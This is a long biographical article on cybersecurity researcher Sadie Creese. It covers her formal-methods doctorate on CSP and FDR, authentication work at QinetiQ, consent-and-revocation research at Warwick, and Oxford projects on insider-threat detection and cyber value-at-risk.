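# Sadie Creese: a career in cybersecurity research, from formal methods to Oxford

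## Education and a doctorate on proving networks correct, to 2001

Sadie Creese is a British computer scientist who is a professor of cybersecurity at Oxford and a fellow of Worcester College. She was the founding director of Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, which studies how well countries can protect themselves online, and is still one of its directors. She trained in a more mathematical part of computer science, proving that networks of communicating machines do what their designers intended.

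Creese has a BSc in mathematics and philosophy, an MSc in computation and a DPhil, Oxford's name for a doctorate, in computer science. Biographies differ on where she took the BSc. *Professor Sadie Creese*, from Worcester College, Oxford, lists the BSc as from "North London", presumably the University of North London, and the other two degrees as from Oxford. At least one widely read online biography lists all three as from Oxford. The college is the better authority. The confusion probably arose because *Sadie Creese*, from the University of Oxford Department of Computer Science, names Oxford for the doctorate and then adds the MSc and the BSc without naming a university for either.

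Creese's 1997 master's dissertation was about an inductive technique for modelling networks of arbitrary layout, and her doctorate pursued the same question. Bill Roscoe, who helped build the theory she used, supervised the doctorate. The University of Oxford Department of Computer Science's *Theses of old members* lists her thesis, *Data independent induction: CSP model checking of arbitrary sized networks*, under 2001.

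### Formal methods, CSP and FDR

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for describing a system exactly and proving that it has a stated property. The usual alternative is testing, but almost any real system has more inputs and possible orders of events than anyone can try. Mazur (2010) gives the example of security protocols in *Model Checking Systems with Replicated Components using CSP*, a later Oxford thesis on the same problem as Creese's. These protocols are among the shortest programs in use, yet formal methods have found attacks on some that had been considered secure for years.

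Some formal methods need a person to construct the proof, but in model checking a program does this work. The user writes a model of the system and a specification, and the program explores every state the model can reach to test whether the specification always holds. If it fails, the program returns the sequence of events that led to the failure, which makes model checkers very good at finding bugs. The drawback is that the number of states multiplies with every added part. Ten nodes with five states each have 5¹⁰ possible combinations, nearly ten million.

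Creese wrote her models in CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes), a notation for systems whose parts run at once and exchange messages. Tony Hoare introduced it in 1978, and Hoare, Roscoe and Stephen Brookes developed it into a full algebra in 1984. A CSP process is a description of the events a component can take part in, and in what order. A buffer with room for a single message, for instance, is

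Buffer = in?x → out!x → Buffer

This process accepts any message x on the channel "in", sends x on the channel "out", and starts again. Processes that run in parallel perform their shared events together, and the modeller can hide events that should not be visible from outside.

The specification in CSP is a process too. An implementation meets it by *refining* it, which means having no behaviour that the specification lacks. In the simplest version a behaviour is a trace, a finite sequence of visible events, and the definition is

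Spec ⊑ Impl exactly when traces(Impl) ⊆ traces(Spec)

Comparing traces alone is a weak test, because a process that never does anything passes it for every specification. A stricter test also compares failures, which record what a process can refuse to do after a given trace. The model checker FDR (Failures/Divergences Refinement) makes these comparisons automatically.

### From one size to every size

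FDR can check whether a network of three or ten nodes meets its specification, but each check covers only one size. Protocol designers usually want to know whether the specification holds at every size, and no general procedure can always decide that. A model with a size parameter n can simulate the first n steps of any computer program, so a procedure that always gave an answer for every n could also decide whether any given program ever stops, which is impossible.

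Methods that work for many networks, though not for all, are still worth having, and an obvious candidate is induction. Write P for a node, S for the specification and ⊕ for the operation that joins a component to a network. The user chooses a further process I, the invariant, which is meant to describe the joint behaviour of any number of nodes. FDR then makes these checks:

- I ⊑ P, so that a single node refines the invariant;
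- I ⊑ I ⊕ P, so that the invariant with one more node attached still refines the invariant;
- S ⊑ I, so that whatever refines the invariant also meets the specification.

If a component of a network is replaced with one that refines it, the new network refines the old one. Since P refines I, a network of two nodes refines I ⊕ P, which refines I. The same reasoning extends to three nodes and then to any larger number. Every network in the series therefore refines I and meets S, and FDR needs to do only a finite amount of work.

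A chain of one-place buffers is a good textbook illustration, taken from Wolper and Lovinfosse's 1989 paper *Verifying Properties of Large Sets of Processes with Network Invariants* rather than from Creese's thesis. Each buffer's output connects to the next buffer's input, and these links are hidden. The claim is that a chain of any length delivers every message once, in order of arrival.

A model checker cannot explore the natural invariant, "a buffer of some capacity", because a process that can hold any number of messages has infinitely many states. Wolper and Lovinfosse avoided this problem by using only three message values, m0, m1 and m2. A buffer's behaviour does not depend on what a message contains, so it is enough to follow one kind of stream: some m0s, a single m1, more m0s, a single m2, then m0s forever. If a chain could lose, duplicate or swap messages, the error would appear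 in the output when the affected messages were marked m1 and m2. The invariant is a small process that emits streams of exactly this form. A simplified version has three states: before the m1, between the m1 and the m2, and after the m2.

Here the source of the messages takes the place of the first node, and it emits the right kind of stream by construction. When one buffer is attached to the invariant, the pair has at most twelve states, because the buffer is either empty or holds m0, m1 or m2. In every state, the buffer must send what it holds before it accepts anything more. The messages therefore leave in the order they entered, and the invariant with a buffer attached still refines the invariant, which proves the result for chains of every length.

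### Why names cause trouble

The buffers in the chain are anonymous, but the nodes in many real networks have names, which messages carry as addresses and a node may store to identify a neighbour. Names undermine the inductive argument because their number grows with the network. In a network of four nodes, the node process, the invariant and the specification all range over a set of four names. Adding a node changes all three, so FDR's results for four names are about different processes from those in a five-node network. The proof then needs infinitely many inductions, one for each set of names, instead of a single one.

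The repair extends data independence, the trick that let three messages stand for all messages. The concurrency group at the University of Oxford Department of Computer Science defines a program as data independent in a type if all it does with values of that type is input, output, choose, store and copy them, and test them for equality. Theorems about such programs, many of them due to Ranko Lazić, another Oxford doctoral student of the 1990s, give a threshold size for the type. If a check succeeds at that size, it succeeds at every larger size. Mazur's example is a pipeline that must return any item flagged read-only unchanged. FDR checks it with one possible item and then with two, which covers item types of every size because the only possible error is to return a different item from the one that went in.

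Creese and Roscoe applied these theorems to the checks inside the induction, because the network itself is not data independent. It contains one node for each name, so its structure depends on the set of names. Each check involves only some combination of a node, the invariant and the specification, all of which can treat names as values to store, pass on and compare. The user fixes a set of names of the threshold size and runs the checks on FDR. If they succeed, data independence means that they also succeed for every larger set of names, so the induction holds for those sets too. The user checks the few networks below the threshold directly.

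The title of Roscoe and Creese's 1999 paper, *Verifying an infinite family of inductions simultaneously using data independence and FDR*, describes the idea most literally. They followed it with *Data independent induction over structured networks* (2000). In a textbook chapter, *State Explosion and Parameterised Verification* (2010), Roscoe judged that combining induction with data independence can handle many networks that neither can handle alone. He used the combination to prove a family of routing networks correct in general.

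### The Time Triggered Protocol

The most concrete recorded test of the method is Creese and Roscoe's January 1999 case study, *TTP*. The Time Triggered Protocol lets a vehicle's computers share a communication line by transmitting at fixed times. Rushby's *An Overview of Formal Verification For the Time-Triggered Architecture* (2002) gives electronic braking as an example. Each wheel has its own computer, and if one fails, the others adjust their braking force to compensate. This is safe only if all the working computers have the same record of which ones have failed.

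In *Low-overhead Time-Triggered Group Membership* (1997), Katz, Lincoln and Rushby had isolated the part of the protocol that maintains this record. In their version, n processors broadcast in turn, and each keeps a list of the processors it considers members. Bandwidth in a car is scarce, so each broadcast carries only one extra bit, which is true if the sender accepted the previous expected broadcast. Processors may fail to send or receive, but the protocol assumes at most one new fault in any n + 1 consecutive turns.

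A processor removes the current sender from its list if it receives nothing, or if the sender's bit is false while its own is true. It removes itself and stops broadcasting if it rejected the previous broadcast and then receives either nothing or a true bit. These rules should let the working processors remove a faulty one promptly and let the faulty one diagnose itself.

Self-diagnosis failed in the published version when exactly three processors remained in the group. If processors A, B and C broadcast in that order and B misses A's broadcast, B strikes A off its list and broadcasts false in its own turn. A and C correctly strike B off. C then broadcasts false because it rejected B's message. But the rules reset B's bit to true after each of its own broadcasts, so B's bit now differs from C's and B strikes C off too, leaving only itself on its list. B then ignores every later message and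 never removes itself, whereas with a fourth processor in the group, the next broadcast would have led it to do so.

N. Shankar reported the bug by email on 31 January 1998, and Creese and Roscoe found it independently with FDR; the corrected paper credits both discoveries. In the correction, B removes itself as soon as it receives C's false bit. Katz and colleagues had missed this narrow bug despite a hand proof for every n, built on an invariant with eight clauses. They had also run a state-exploration program on a ring of six processors with up to three faults, covering almost two million states. That run could not have reached the bug, because a ring of six needs three faults to shrink to three members and a fourth to trigger the error.

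Creese and Roscoe then extended their verification from particular network sizes to all sizes. The published protocol determines whose turn it is by arithmetic on slot numbers, but a data independent process may not do arithmetic on names. They generalised the protocol in several ways to make it data independent in the nodes, and produced an inductive proof that FDR could check. They also studied bisimulation as a means of compression, in which FDR merges states with matching behaviour so that there are fewer to explore.

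### The missing invariant

FDR checks an invariant but does not find one. Finding one can take ingenuity, and in Creese and Roscoe's method it must also be data independent in the names. Wolper and Lovinfosse also treated a ring of nodes in which only the holder of a token may use a shared resource. An open chain of such nodes can contain more than one token, so they chose an invariant that permits any behaviour once a second token arrives, and relied on the node that closes the ring to rule out a second token.

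Wolper and Lovinfosse proved that some correct networks have no finite-state invariant. If every correct network had an invariant, one could search for it while also checking larger and larger sizes of the network for a failure, and one of the two searches would always end. That would be a general procedure for deciding whether a network is correct, and no such procedure exists. They also proved that no program can always tell whether a given network has an invariant.

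Creese moved to security research at QinetiQ, a British defence technology company, and others at Oxford took up the problem. Mazur replaced the invariant with counting, using an abstract model that records only how many nodes are in each state, up to a threshold. With a threshold of two, the possible counts are none, one and "two or more". The model is then the same for every sufficiently large network, and a program can build it without human help. Named nodes are also a problem for this method, because counting discards which node is in which state. Mazur extended the method to handle them, but proved that the general question is then undecidable, so the extended method cannot settle every case.

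*The challenges and triumphs of CSP–based formal verification* (Roscoe and Antonino, 2024) still lists data independent induction among the ways of scaling up to large systems, although its examples use other techniques.

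## Security research at QinetiQ and a professorship at Warwick, 2001 to 2011

Creese's next known employer was QinetiQ, where she applied formal methods to computer security. QinetiQ was formed in 2001, when three quarters of DERA, the Ministry of Defence's research agency, became a separate company. McCormack (2006) reported in *A-Z Of Employers* that QinetiQ had more than 11,400 staff and an annual turnover of over £1 billion. The company developed military technology and looked for civil uses for it.

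It is unclear when Creese joined QinetiQ. The earliest dated record of her there is a magazine article from 2003, when she was technical manager for security assurance. The University of Oxford Department of Computer Science also mentions a period as a research scientist specialising in security for the Ministry of Defence, but gives no dates. This could have been at DERA, which belonged to the Ministry, before QinetiQ existed, or it could have been a separate post.

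By April 2006 Creese was Strategic Research Manager in QinetiQ's information security division, and later that year she was strategy manager for its Trusted Information Management division. Her last post there, according to the Royal Society, was Director of Strategic Programmes for Trusted Information Management. She left QinetiQ in April 2007, so she probably held that post for less than a year.

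The 2003 article *Future Challenges in Pervasive Computing Environments*, published by SC Media, illustrates her research at the time. "Pervasive computing" meant small networked computers in clothes, homes and streets. Creese expected phones that doubled as credit cards and fridges that ordered food. She also expected employees to wear such devices into the office without thinking about it, which would make it hard to defend a company network at its boundary.

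QinetiQ was a partner in MAFTIA, a European project to spread data and security services over many servers so that a network could stay secure after an intruder had taken over some of them. It was also investigating whether formal methods could identify patterns in how viruses behave. Antivirus programs recognised known viruses by their "signatures", but patterns of behaviour might catch whole classes of viruses before anyone had seen an example. Creese's own papers from these years are mostly about how devices with no trusted authority in common can authenticate each other.

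### Authentication between strangers

Two devices that have never met can exchange public keys by radio. Anyone can use a device's public key to encrypt a message that only that device can read. But neither device can be sure whose key it has received. Websites solve this with certificates, in which an authority both sides trust signs a statement that a key belongs to a particular name.

Certificates work badly for pervasive computing. The devices may share no certificate authority, or may be unable to reach one when they need it. A name may also be the wrong thing to certify. Someone printing a confidential document in a hotel lobby wants it to go to the printer in front of them, and cannot tell from a certificate for "Printer 4471" which machine that is.

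Creese, Roscoe, Michael Goldsmith and Irfan Zakiuddin took up the problem in *Authentication in pervasive computing*, a paper for a conference in March 2003. In the published version, *Authentication for Pervasive Computing* (2004), they argued that existing notions of authentication were unsuitable for this setting and needed revising. The work was part of FORWARD, a collaboration that Creese led with funding from the Department of Trade and Industry (DTI).

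Security researchers usually assume the kind of attacker that Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described in 1983. This attacker controls the whole network and can read, block, alter and invent messages, but cannot break the encryption. Two devices that share no secrets and can communicate only over this network cannot authenticate each other, because the attacker can impersonate each of them to the other. *Formal analysis of device authentication applications in ubiquitous computing* (2010) formally proved that authentication between such devices is impossible over a single channel.

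The solution was a second channel over which the attacker has less power. Creese and her co-authors called this an empirical channel. It often involves a person, such as a user reading a code from a screen. Someone looking over the user's shoulder may see the code but cannot change it. The group formalised this weaker attacker in *The attacker in ubiquitous computing environments* (2003). Creese, Goldsmith, Harrison and colleagues (2005) refined the classification of empirical channels, which is based on what an attacker can do on each, and studied three protocols in depth.

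A short code can take the place of the authority, as in this simplified example. A phone and a printer send each other their public keys by radio. Each device then calculates a code from its own key and the one it received, and displays it. If an attacker has replaced the keys in transit, the two devices will have used different keys, and the codes will almost certainly differ. The user goes ahead only if the codes match. The user doesn't need to understand cryptography, but does need to know which two devices are meant to connect.

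The code must be short enough for people to compare, but a short code is easier to attack. There are only a million six-digit codes, so an attacker could generate keys until one produced a match. This would take about a million attempts, which is easy for a computer. A protocol can prevent this search by adding random numbers to the calculation. Each device first sends a sealed version of its number, which it cannot change afterwards, and the devices reveal the numbers only when both sealed versions have arrived. The attacker then has to choose keys before anyone can know the code. With six digits, each attempt has a one in a million chance of a match, and the user is likely to notice a failed attempt.

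CSP was well suited to checking such protocols. Each device and the attacker are modelled as processes, and FDR searches for a sequence of events that ends with a device accepting the wrong key. A program called Casper produces the CSP model from a shorter description of the protocol. The attacker controls every message in the standard version, so the researchers had to adapt it to limit the attacker's power over the empirical channels.

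In *Bootstrapping multi-party ad-hoc security*, Creese, Goldsmith and colleagues (2006) reported that the protocols for two devices were easy to verify in this way, but that a protocol that let a group of users form a secure network was harder. One likely reason is that a group can have any number of members, a problem familiar from Creese's doctorate.

### The Cyber Security Knowledge Transfer Network

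The DTI also paid for the Cyber Security Knowledge Transfer Network, where Creese moved from doing research to organising other people's. Knowledge transfer networks brought together companies, universities and government departments interested in the same technology, and this was the eighteenth the DTI had backed. According to the University of Southampton, Creese led its development from the original concept and directed it from January 2006, when QinetiQ received the contract, until she left the company.

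In a 2006 article for BCS, the British computing society, Creese argued that the UK had plenty of security expertise but the effort was fragmented, with each sector working on its own problems. The network was to be a single national focal point. Membership was free and open to anyone, from multinational companies to individual researchers. Members could attend events, propose working groups and apply for grants of up to £5,000, with a decision promised within three weeks.

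A steering committee chose the network's strategy and allocated an initial budget of £1.8 million. SecurityWorldMarket, a trade news site, reported in April 2006 that Robert Ghanea-Hercock of BT chaired the committee and that most of its members came from industry, including Visa, BP, British Airways and Microsoft. Several government departments and universities also had seats.

The formal launch took place at the London Stock Exchange in May 2006. SecurityWorldMarket's *Cyber Security Knowledge Transfer Network headed by Qinetiq announces four working groups* (2006) describes the first groups:

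- Identity management: how banks and other financial companies had handled digital identity cheaply on a global scale, and what the government could learn from them for projects such as national identity cards.
- Human issues: how to deal with weaknesses that arise through a system's users, such as their vulnerability to phishing.
- Trusted computing: what uses and business models there might be for computers with built-in hardware that helps to verify their software.
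- Metrics: how to measure how well a security product protects against threats and reduces business risk.

Each group had three months to deliver a specific output. Only the human issues group received money from the network's budget. The other three relied on organisations or individuals willing to run them unpaid, which made the deadline ambitious.

Accounts of Creese's career contain little about the groups' own reports, and the network's influence is easier to see in research funding. The network collected views on what a new £10 million government programme, the Network Security Innovation Platform, should cover, and had a seat in the core group that oversaw it. By the time of Creese's article, the platform had made the way people interact with security systems one of its priorities, and the government had included the subject in its research competitions for autumn 2006 and spring 2007.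 The competitions were for better ways to explain security to non-specialists and system designs that would reduce fraud by insiders. These aims overlap closely with the remit of the human issues group, although other members of the core group may have wanted the same thing.

### The e-Security Group at Warwick

Creese moved to the University of Warwick in 2007 as Professor and Director of e-Security at the International Digital Laboratory. The laboratory was part of WMG, a Warwick department that specialises in research with industry. Goldsmith, her co-author on the authentication papers, also worked in the e-Security Group. Other members included Nick Papanikolaou, who researched privacy, and Ioannis Agrafiotis, whose doctorate Creese and Goldsmith supervised.

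According to a biography from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, Creese had leading roles in more than £2.5 million of funded research after she joined academia in 2007. The sponsors included companies, the government, two UK research councils and the European Commission. By the time she left Warwick, her interests ranged from intrusion detection to how people perceive risk, and she sat on the executive board of the Cloud Security Alliance's UK and Ireland chapter.

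The best-documented project of the Warwick years is EnCoRe, short for Ensuring Consent and Revocation. The whole consortium had a budget of £3.6 million, so the £2.5 million in Creese's biography presumably counts only the parts she was responsible for. *Announcing EnCoRe (Ensuring Consent and Revocation)* (2008), from Hewlett-Packard's research laboratories, gives the project's dates as June 2008 to November 2011. Warwick's partners were Hewlett-Packard, QinetiQ, the engineering company HW Communications, the London School of Economics and Oxford's Ethox Centre, which studies medical ethics. Much of the money came from the Technology Strategy Board, the body behind the Network Security Innovation Platform. Two research councils also contributed.

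EnCoRe aimed to make giving consent to the use of personal data as easy as turning on a tap, and withdrawing it as easy as turning the tap off. People usually gave consent once, in vague terms, and had no practical way to change their minds. Withdrawal is technically harder than consent because by then an organisation may have copied the data, used it and passed it on. Papanikolaou noted in *Ensuring Consent and Revocation* that there was no commonly accepted standard even for granting consent.

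### A logic of consent

The Warwick group specified precisely what giving and withdrawing consent should do. In *Enhancing user's privacy*, Agrafiotis (2012) used transcripts of EnCoRe's focus groups to build a model of the choices people wanted. One result was the idea of "informed revocation", the counterpart of informed consent. It means that people should understand what will happen if they withdraw their permission.

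Agrafiotis then turned the model into a logic in the style that Tony Hoare, the inventor of CSP, had introduced for computer programs in 1969. A rule in this style has the form

{P} action {Q}

and means that if P is true before the action, Q is true after it. Suppose that an employer may store, process and share Mary's address, and that Mary withdraws her permission to share it. A simplified version of the rule would be

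{may store, process and share} revoke sharing {may store and process, may not share}

The full logic covers granting and revoking rights, deleting and updating data, and notifying people about its use. It must also track third parties that received the data from the original organisation. If Mary's employer has passed her address to a pension company, she may want to withdraw permission from either or both.

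Agrafiotis listed properties that any sensible system of this kind should have, and called them healthiness conditions. For example, an organisation with the right to share data should also have the right to process it. A third party should not be able to take rights away from the organisation that supplied the data. The person should be able to revoke a third party's rights without affecting the original organisation's, and to have the data deleted regardless of their earlier choices. Agrafiotis proved the conditions with Maude, a program that can explore a model much as FDR does.

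Timing made the logic harder to apply. A person might withdraw consent and then restore it before the first instruction has reached every organisation with a copy. If the instructions reach organisations in different orders, one could end up with permission while another has none. Agrafiotis treated this "rapid changing of mind" as a separate problem, along with how to handle a person who wants different rules for different organisations.

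The logic was then applied to three case studies. In the first, an employee called Mary joins a company, signs up for services, marries, is promoted, moves abroad, falls ill and leaves, and the logic has to describe how the permissions on her data change at each step. The third was about the government's Identity Assurance Programme, a plan for people to prove who they were when using public services online.

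The second case study covered the Oxford Radcliffe Biobank, which keeps patients' tissue samples for research. Patients could choose which studies might use their samples and data, and change those choices later. Agrafiotis, Creese and Goldsmith (2012) found that writing the biobank's requirements in the logic exposed ambiguities that they had to resolve before a computer system could enforce the requirements. For instance, a patient who "withdraws" from a study might want the researchers to destroy the sample, or only to stop using it in new work.

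A proof about the logic does not guarantee that software follows it, so Agrafiotis also used the logic to generate tests. Each rule gives a starting state, an action and the state that should result. A tester puts the software into the starting state, performs the action and checks the resulting state against the rule. HW Communications wrote the code to run these tests on the EnCoRe prototype, and the tests found faults in the prototype. Creese's 2003 article had listed automatic test generation among the uses of formal methods at QinetiQ, and her group now applied it to privacy. The tests could show whether a system carried out a person's choices correctly, but they could not detect a copy of the data that an organisation kept outside the system.

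By 2011 the project was promoting its approach as "dynamic consent", meaning consent that people can adjust over time. In its entry in the Technology Strategy Board's *Ensuring trust in digital services* (2011), the project claimed that dynamic consent could transform the ethical oversight of biobanks, though the partners had only begun discussions about putting the technology into use. The entry lists Oxford as a partner but no longer mentions Warwick, which fits the e-Security Group's transfer to Oxford around that time.

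## The move to Oxford: a research centre, doctoral training and work on cyber risk, from 2011

Creese became Professor of Cybersecurity at Oxford on 1 October 2011, according to the university. She returned to the computer science department, which her former doctoral supervisor, Bill Roscoe, now headed. Andrew Martin, an Oxford computer scientist, had announced the appointment on the university's website. He wrote that Michael Goldsmith and about eight other research staff would come with her from Warwick, and that the aim was to create a large centre of expertise in cybersecurity. Martin had been promoting the idea for some time.

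### The Cyber Security Centre

The centre opened less than six months later, with Creese as director. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Embraces Cyber Security* (2012) describes the launch at the Ashmolean Museum on 26 March 2012, where speakers included the Cabinet Office's director of cybersecurity. The centre was to study how individuals, companies and countries could anticipate, detect, withstand and recover from attacks. It brought computer scientists together with staff from the Blavatnik School of Government, the Saïd Business School, the university's computing service, the Oxford e-Research Centre and the Oxford Internet Institute.

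At its launch the centre had more than 12 permanent academics, over 25 research staff and 18 doctoral students. Their research, worth over £5 million, was already under way, so the centre's first contribution was to coordinate it. The Register's *Oxford Uni chucks big brains at ivy-covered cybersecurity hub* (2012) lists some of the projects, which ranged from securing home networks and mobile payments to detecting messages that terrorists had hidden in other data.

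In 2012 GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, recognised Oxford as one of eight Academic Centres of Excellence in Cyber Security Research. The recognition came with a small grant. UKRI's public record of it, *Academic Centre of Excellence in Cyber Security Research*, states that Oxford could not spend the money on research, only on sharing its work and attracting further support. Martin, writing for the University of Oxford, welcomed the recognition and thought GCHQ knew which research would be useful, but also thought a university would lose its standing if it became, or seemed to become, a tool of the state. Martin saw another tension in staffing, because security agencies mostly employ citizens with clearance, whereas Oxford's researchers came from all over the world.

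Oxford kept the title in 2017, when there were 14 such centres. Cyber Security Oxford's *Oxford cyber security research is ACE!* reports that the first application covered ten academics and the second nineteen. Martin led this side of the work. Cyber Security Oxford is now the name of a network of researchers across the university. A later Saïd Business School biography calls Creese co-director of the Cyber Security Centre.

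Creese's biographies from the University of Oxford Department of Computer Science and the Oxford Martin School call her the founding director of an Oxford cybersecurity network "launched in 2008", when she was working at Warwick. In 2012, however, the university said that the new centre would coordinate Oxford's cybersecurity research for the first time. The department adds that the network is now called CyberSecurity@Oxford, which suggests that it is the body launched in 2012. The simplest explanation is that 2008 is a mistake that one biography copied from the other. An earlier, informal network is possible, but neither biography explains how Creese could have founded one from Warwick.

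### Doctoral training and teaching

Oxford's Centre for Doctoral Training in Cyber Security, directed by Martin, opened in October 2013 with a government grant of £3.65 million. The university announced it in *Oxford and Royal Holloway to train cyber security graduates*, together with a similar centre at Royal Holloway, University of London. The two centres were to produce at least 66 doctoral graduates over seven years. Oxford's themes were the security of large datasets, computers that control physical machinery and systems that must respond in real time, and ways to verify that systems work correctly.

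A doctorate there took four years. Infosecurity Magazine's *Oxford Expands its Cybersecurity Education* describes a first year of intensive study before students began their research. They took courses in systems design, human factors, criminology, international relations and ethics. They also visited companies and attended "deep dive days", where practitioners explained the problems they faced. The centre admitted about 16 students a year, some with degrees in law or public policy rather than computer science. Hobbs reports in *Oxford University Centre for Doctoral Training in Cyber Security receives additional £3.5m* that it had around 45 students when the government renewed its funding in 2016.

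UKRI's summary of the two training grants does not name the investigators, so the evidence for Creese's part in the centre comes mainly from her publications. She and Goldsmith wrote papers with at least three of the centre's students, Louise Axon, Bushra Alahmadi and Rodrigo Carvalho. The paper with Carvalho was about online banking fraud. Those with Axon and Alahmadi were about sonification, which turns data into sound, so that security staff can monitor a network by ear. The joint papers do not establish whether she was the students' official supervisor.

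The University of Oxford's Department of Computer Science lists Creese as teaching a second-year course in computer security and an advanced course for undergraduates and master's students. She has chaired the examiners for the MSc in computer science. Outside the department, she has lectured to senior public officials at the Blavatnik School and taught on the Saïd Business School's MBA. She is course director of the business school's online programme, Cybersecurity for Business Leaders.

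### The insider threat

An insider threat is the risk of harm from people who already have legitimate access to an organisation's systems, such as employees, contractors and suppliers. Defences against outsiders do little to stop them. From about 2012 Creese and David Upton, a professor of operations management at the Saïd Business School, led a project called Corporate Insider Threat Detection. The Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, then part of MI5, sponsored it. The team of 16 included psychologists, criminologists and business academics as well as computer scientists.

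*The Danger from Within* (Upton and Creese, 2014) presented the project's early findings to managers in the *Harvard Business Review*. The team had asked 80 senior managers about insider threats and then studied real incidents in depth. Except in banks and energy companies, most managers knew little about the problem and saw security as the IT department's job. Yet few IT departments had any guidance on which information mattered most or how much risk was acceptable.

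Upton and Creese argued that companies should treat security as they had learned to treat quality and safety, by making it part of everyone's work. They recommended five steps: write a clear policy, warn staff about likely attacks, screen job applicants, audit suppliers and monitor employees. Their most unusual advice was to stop blocking websites such as Facebook and instead monitor what employees did online for early signs of danger. They wanted companies to monitor as far as the law allowed, and did not discuss employees' loss of privacy.

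The article's statistics are weaker than its case studies. Upton and Creese wrote that at least 80 million insider attacks took place in the United States each year, citing only "various estimates". That would be more than one for every two American workers, which is plausible only on a very broad definition of an attack. Their figures for the growth of the problem came from KPMG and Vormetric, both of which sold security services or products. Upton and Creese also counted careless employees and outsiders who had stolen an insider's password, as in the 2013 attack on the retailer Target, when the thieves used a refrigeration supplier's credentials.

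Their account of motives has a similar problem. They cited research that linked deliberate insider attacks to traits such as narcissism, impulsiveness and low self-esteem. The team was also developing tests to help employers detect dangerous traits in applicants. But studies of known attackers cannot show how many people have the same traits and never carry out an attack. If there are many, most of the applicants rejected by such a test would be harmless.

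### A tool for detecting insiders

The project also produced software that looks for deliberate insider attacks in an organisation's computer records. Erola, Agrafiotis and colleagues (2022), in *Insider-threat detection*, explained how it works and reported trials in three multinational companies. Creese and Goldsmith were among the co-authors. The software builds a profile of each person's normal behaviour and raises three kinds of alert:

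- **Rule alerts** report breaches of company policy and known patterns of attack, which the team had drawn from 80 real cases. One rule detects a username that logs in from two places too far apart for one person to have been in both.
- **Behaviour alerts** report days on which someone departs from their own normal pattern.
- **Combined alerts** report an unusual number or mixture of behaviour alerts for the same person.

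To produce the behaviour alerts, the software takes many daily measurements, such as how many new files a person opens, and groups those that could reveal a particular kind of attack. For example, file activity and network use together might reveal data theft. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, then reduces each group to a few combinations of measurements that keep most of the variation. Normal days cluster together, and the software measures how far a new day lies from the cluster.

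The software measures distance in standard deviations, a measure of how much someone's behaviour usually varies. In a simplified example with one measurement, suppose an employee opens an average of 20 new files a day, with a standard deviation of 5. A day with 40 new files is four standard deviations above the average. The software rates anything above three as high severity and anything between one and three as medium.

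The combined alerts are meant to catch insiders who know how the detection works and keep each day's activity too low to attract attention. A week of small deviations may be more suspicious than a single large one.

Each trial lasted about six months. The table gives the daily number of behaviour and combined alerts.

| Company | Users | Alerts per day | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, IT services | 4,330 | 356 | Unusual behaviour, but no known attack |
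| B, energy | 19,786 | 3,713 | One of eight staged attacks found |
| C, energy | 33,542 | 2,350 | No confirmation of individual alerts |

At company A, the software found an employee who had decrypted more than 35,000 files. The company's security analysts were surprised that they had missed this, but the employee had a legitimate reason for copying the files, which were not sensitive. Nine other employees had each decrypted more than 10,000 files, and these also turned out to be false alarms. The analysts still considered the alerts useful for deciding what to investigate.

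Company B offered the best test, because its staff had imitated eight insider attacks that resembled earlier ones. The software found only one. It could not have detected the other seven, because either the company had not supplied the relevant data or the attack fell in the period from which the software learned what was normal. The staged insider it found was the only user with more than two high-severity alerts on one day, which is a good result but only a single case. An attack already under way during the learning period may look normal afterwards, which is a weakness of the method.

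Company C did not let its analysts comment on individual alerts, for privacy reasons. Erola and colleagues had no reliable record of who was an attacker at Company A or C, so they could not calculate how often the software was right.

The number of alerts is another difficulty. Erola and colleagues considered around 300 a day reasonable for a company with more than 20,000 employees. Company B had 3,713 a day, and the number came close to 300 only when the researchers restricted the count to alerts designed for the staged attacks, which reduced it to 378. A real security team could not do this because it would not know in advance which attacks to expect. However, the researchers had switched on more kinds of alert than a normal installation would need, to learn which were useful.

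The trials tested little of the psychological side of the project. None of the companies supplied data about personality or working relationships, so the software relied only on technical measurements. It was also meant to compare people in similar jobs, but the companies had no usable records of employees' roles.

Even the technical data were hard to obtain. Many records identified a device rather than a person, and some belonged in practice to outside security firms. One of these firms wanted a company to pay for access to the company's own data. The researchers also had to convince personnel departments and a union that no employee was under investigation. They agreed with each company that an alert would not count as evidence of wrongdoing.

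### How much do security controls help?

A related question for insurers is how much a customer's defences reduce its likely losses. Novae, a London insurer, paid Creese's group to study this. *The Relative Effectiveness of widely used Risk Controls and the Real Value of Compliance* (Agrafiotis, Creese and colleagues, 2016) examined security controls such as encryption, staff training and limits on who can use a system. Industry standards tell companies which controls to adopt, and an insurer may take compliance as a sign of lower risk.

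The group built a model with three levels: a company's assets, the harms an attack on them could cause, and the resulting financial loss. A control can reduce the chance that an attack succeeds, the harm if it does, or both. The researchers then tested the model in interviews and focus groups with people who worked in security and insurance.

They had hoped to compare controls using existing data, but found very little of it. Companies often chose controls because a law or regulator required them, and many did not know how to measure whether the controls worked. The available measurements were also hard to convert into losses. A company might know that 30% of its staff would fall for a fake email, but not how often such a mistake would lead to stolen data. Some controls work only if others are in place, so a separate score for each would be misleading.

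Agrafiotis and colleagues therefore produced a framework and a list of the data it would need, rather than a ranking of controls. They found that nobody could say how much compliance was worth, but not that it was worthless. According to Cyber Security Oxford, when Novae launched the report at Lloyd's of London in February 2017, Creese said that companies should look at the weaknesses of what they wanted to protect "instead of simply working to comply with standards".

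The interviews also showed that the insurance market depended little on measurement. Brokers said that after large breaches made the news in the United States, customers who had been buying $5 million of cover wanted $10 million or $20 million, although their own risk had not obviously changed.

### Cyber value-at-risk

The insurer AXIS took over the sponsorship from Novae, and Creese was principal investigator of the next project, which aimed to calculate cyber value-at-risk, an estimate of how much an organisation could lose to cyberattacks and how likely each loss is. The idea comes from finance, where an investment with a one-year value-at-risk of $10 million at the 95% level has a 5% chance of losing more than $10 million in that year.

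*Calculating residual cyber-risk* (2020), by the University of Oxford and AXIS, extends the financial version to include how well controls work, how they depend on each other, and how one harm leads to another. The researchers used more than 70 real insurance claims to draw "harm trees", which start with an attack and branch into its consequences. For instance, a stolen password might expose customers' records, and the company might then have to pay for lawyers, fines and credit monitoring.

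The model assumes that each control either works completely, protecting the asset and stopping the harm from spreading, or fails completely. Suppose a data theft costs $1 million to investigate, and another $9 million if the thief can read the data. Without encryption, the loss is $10 million. If the company adds encryption that works 80% of the time, it has an 80% chance of losing $1 million and a 20% chance of still losing $10 million, an average of $2.8 million.

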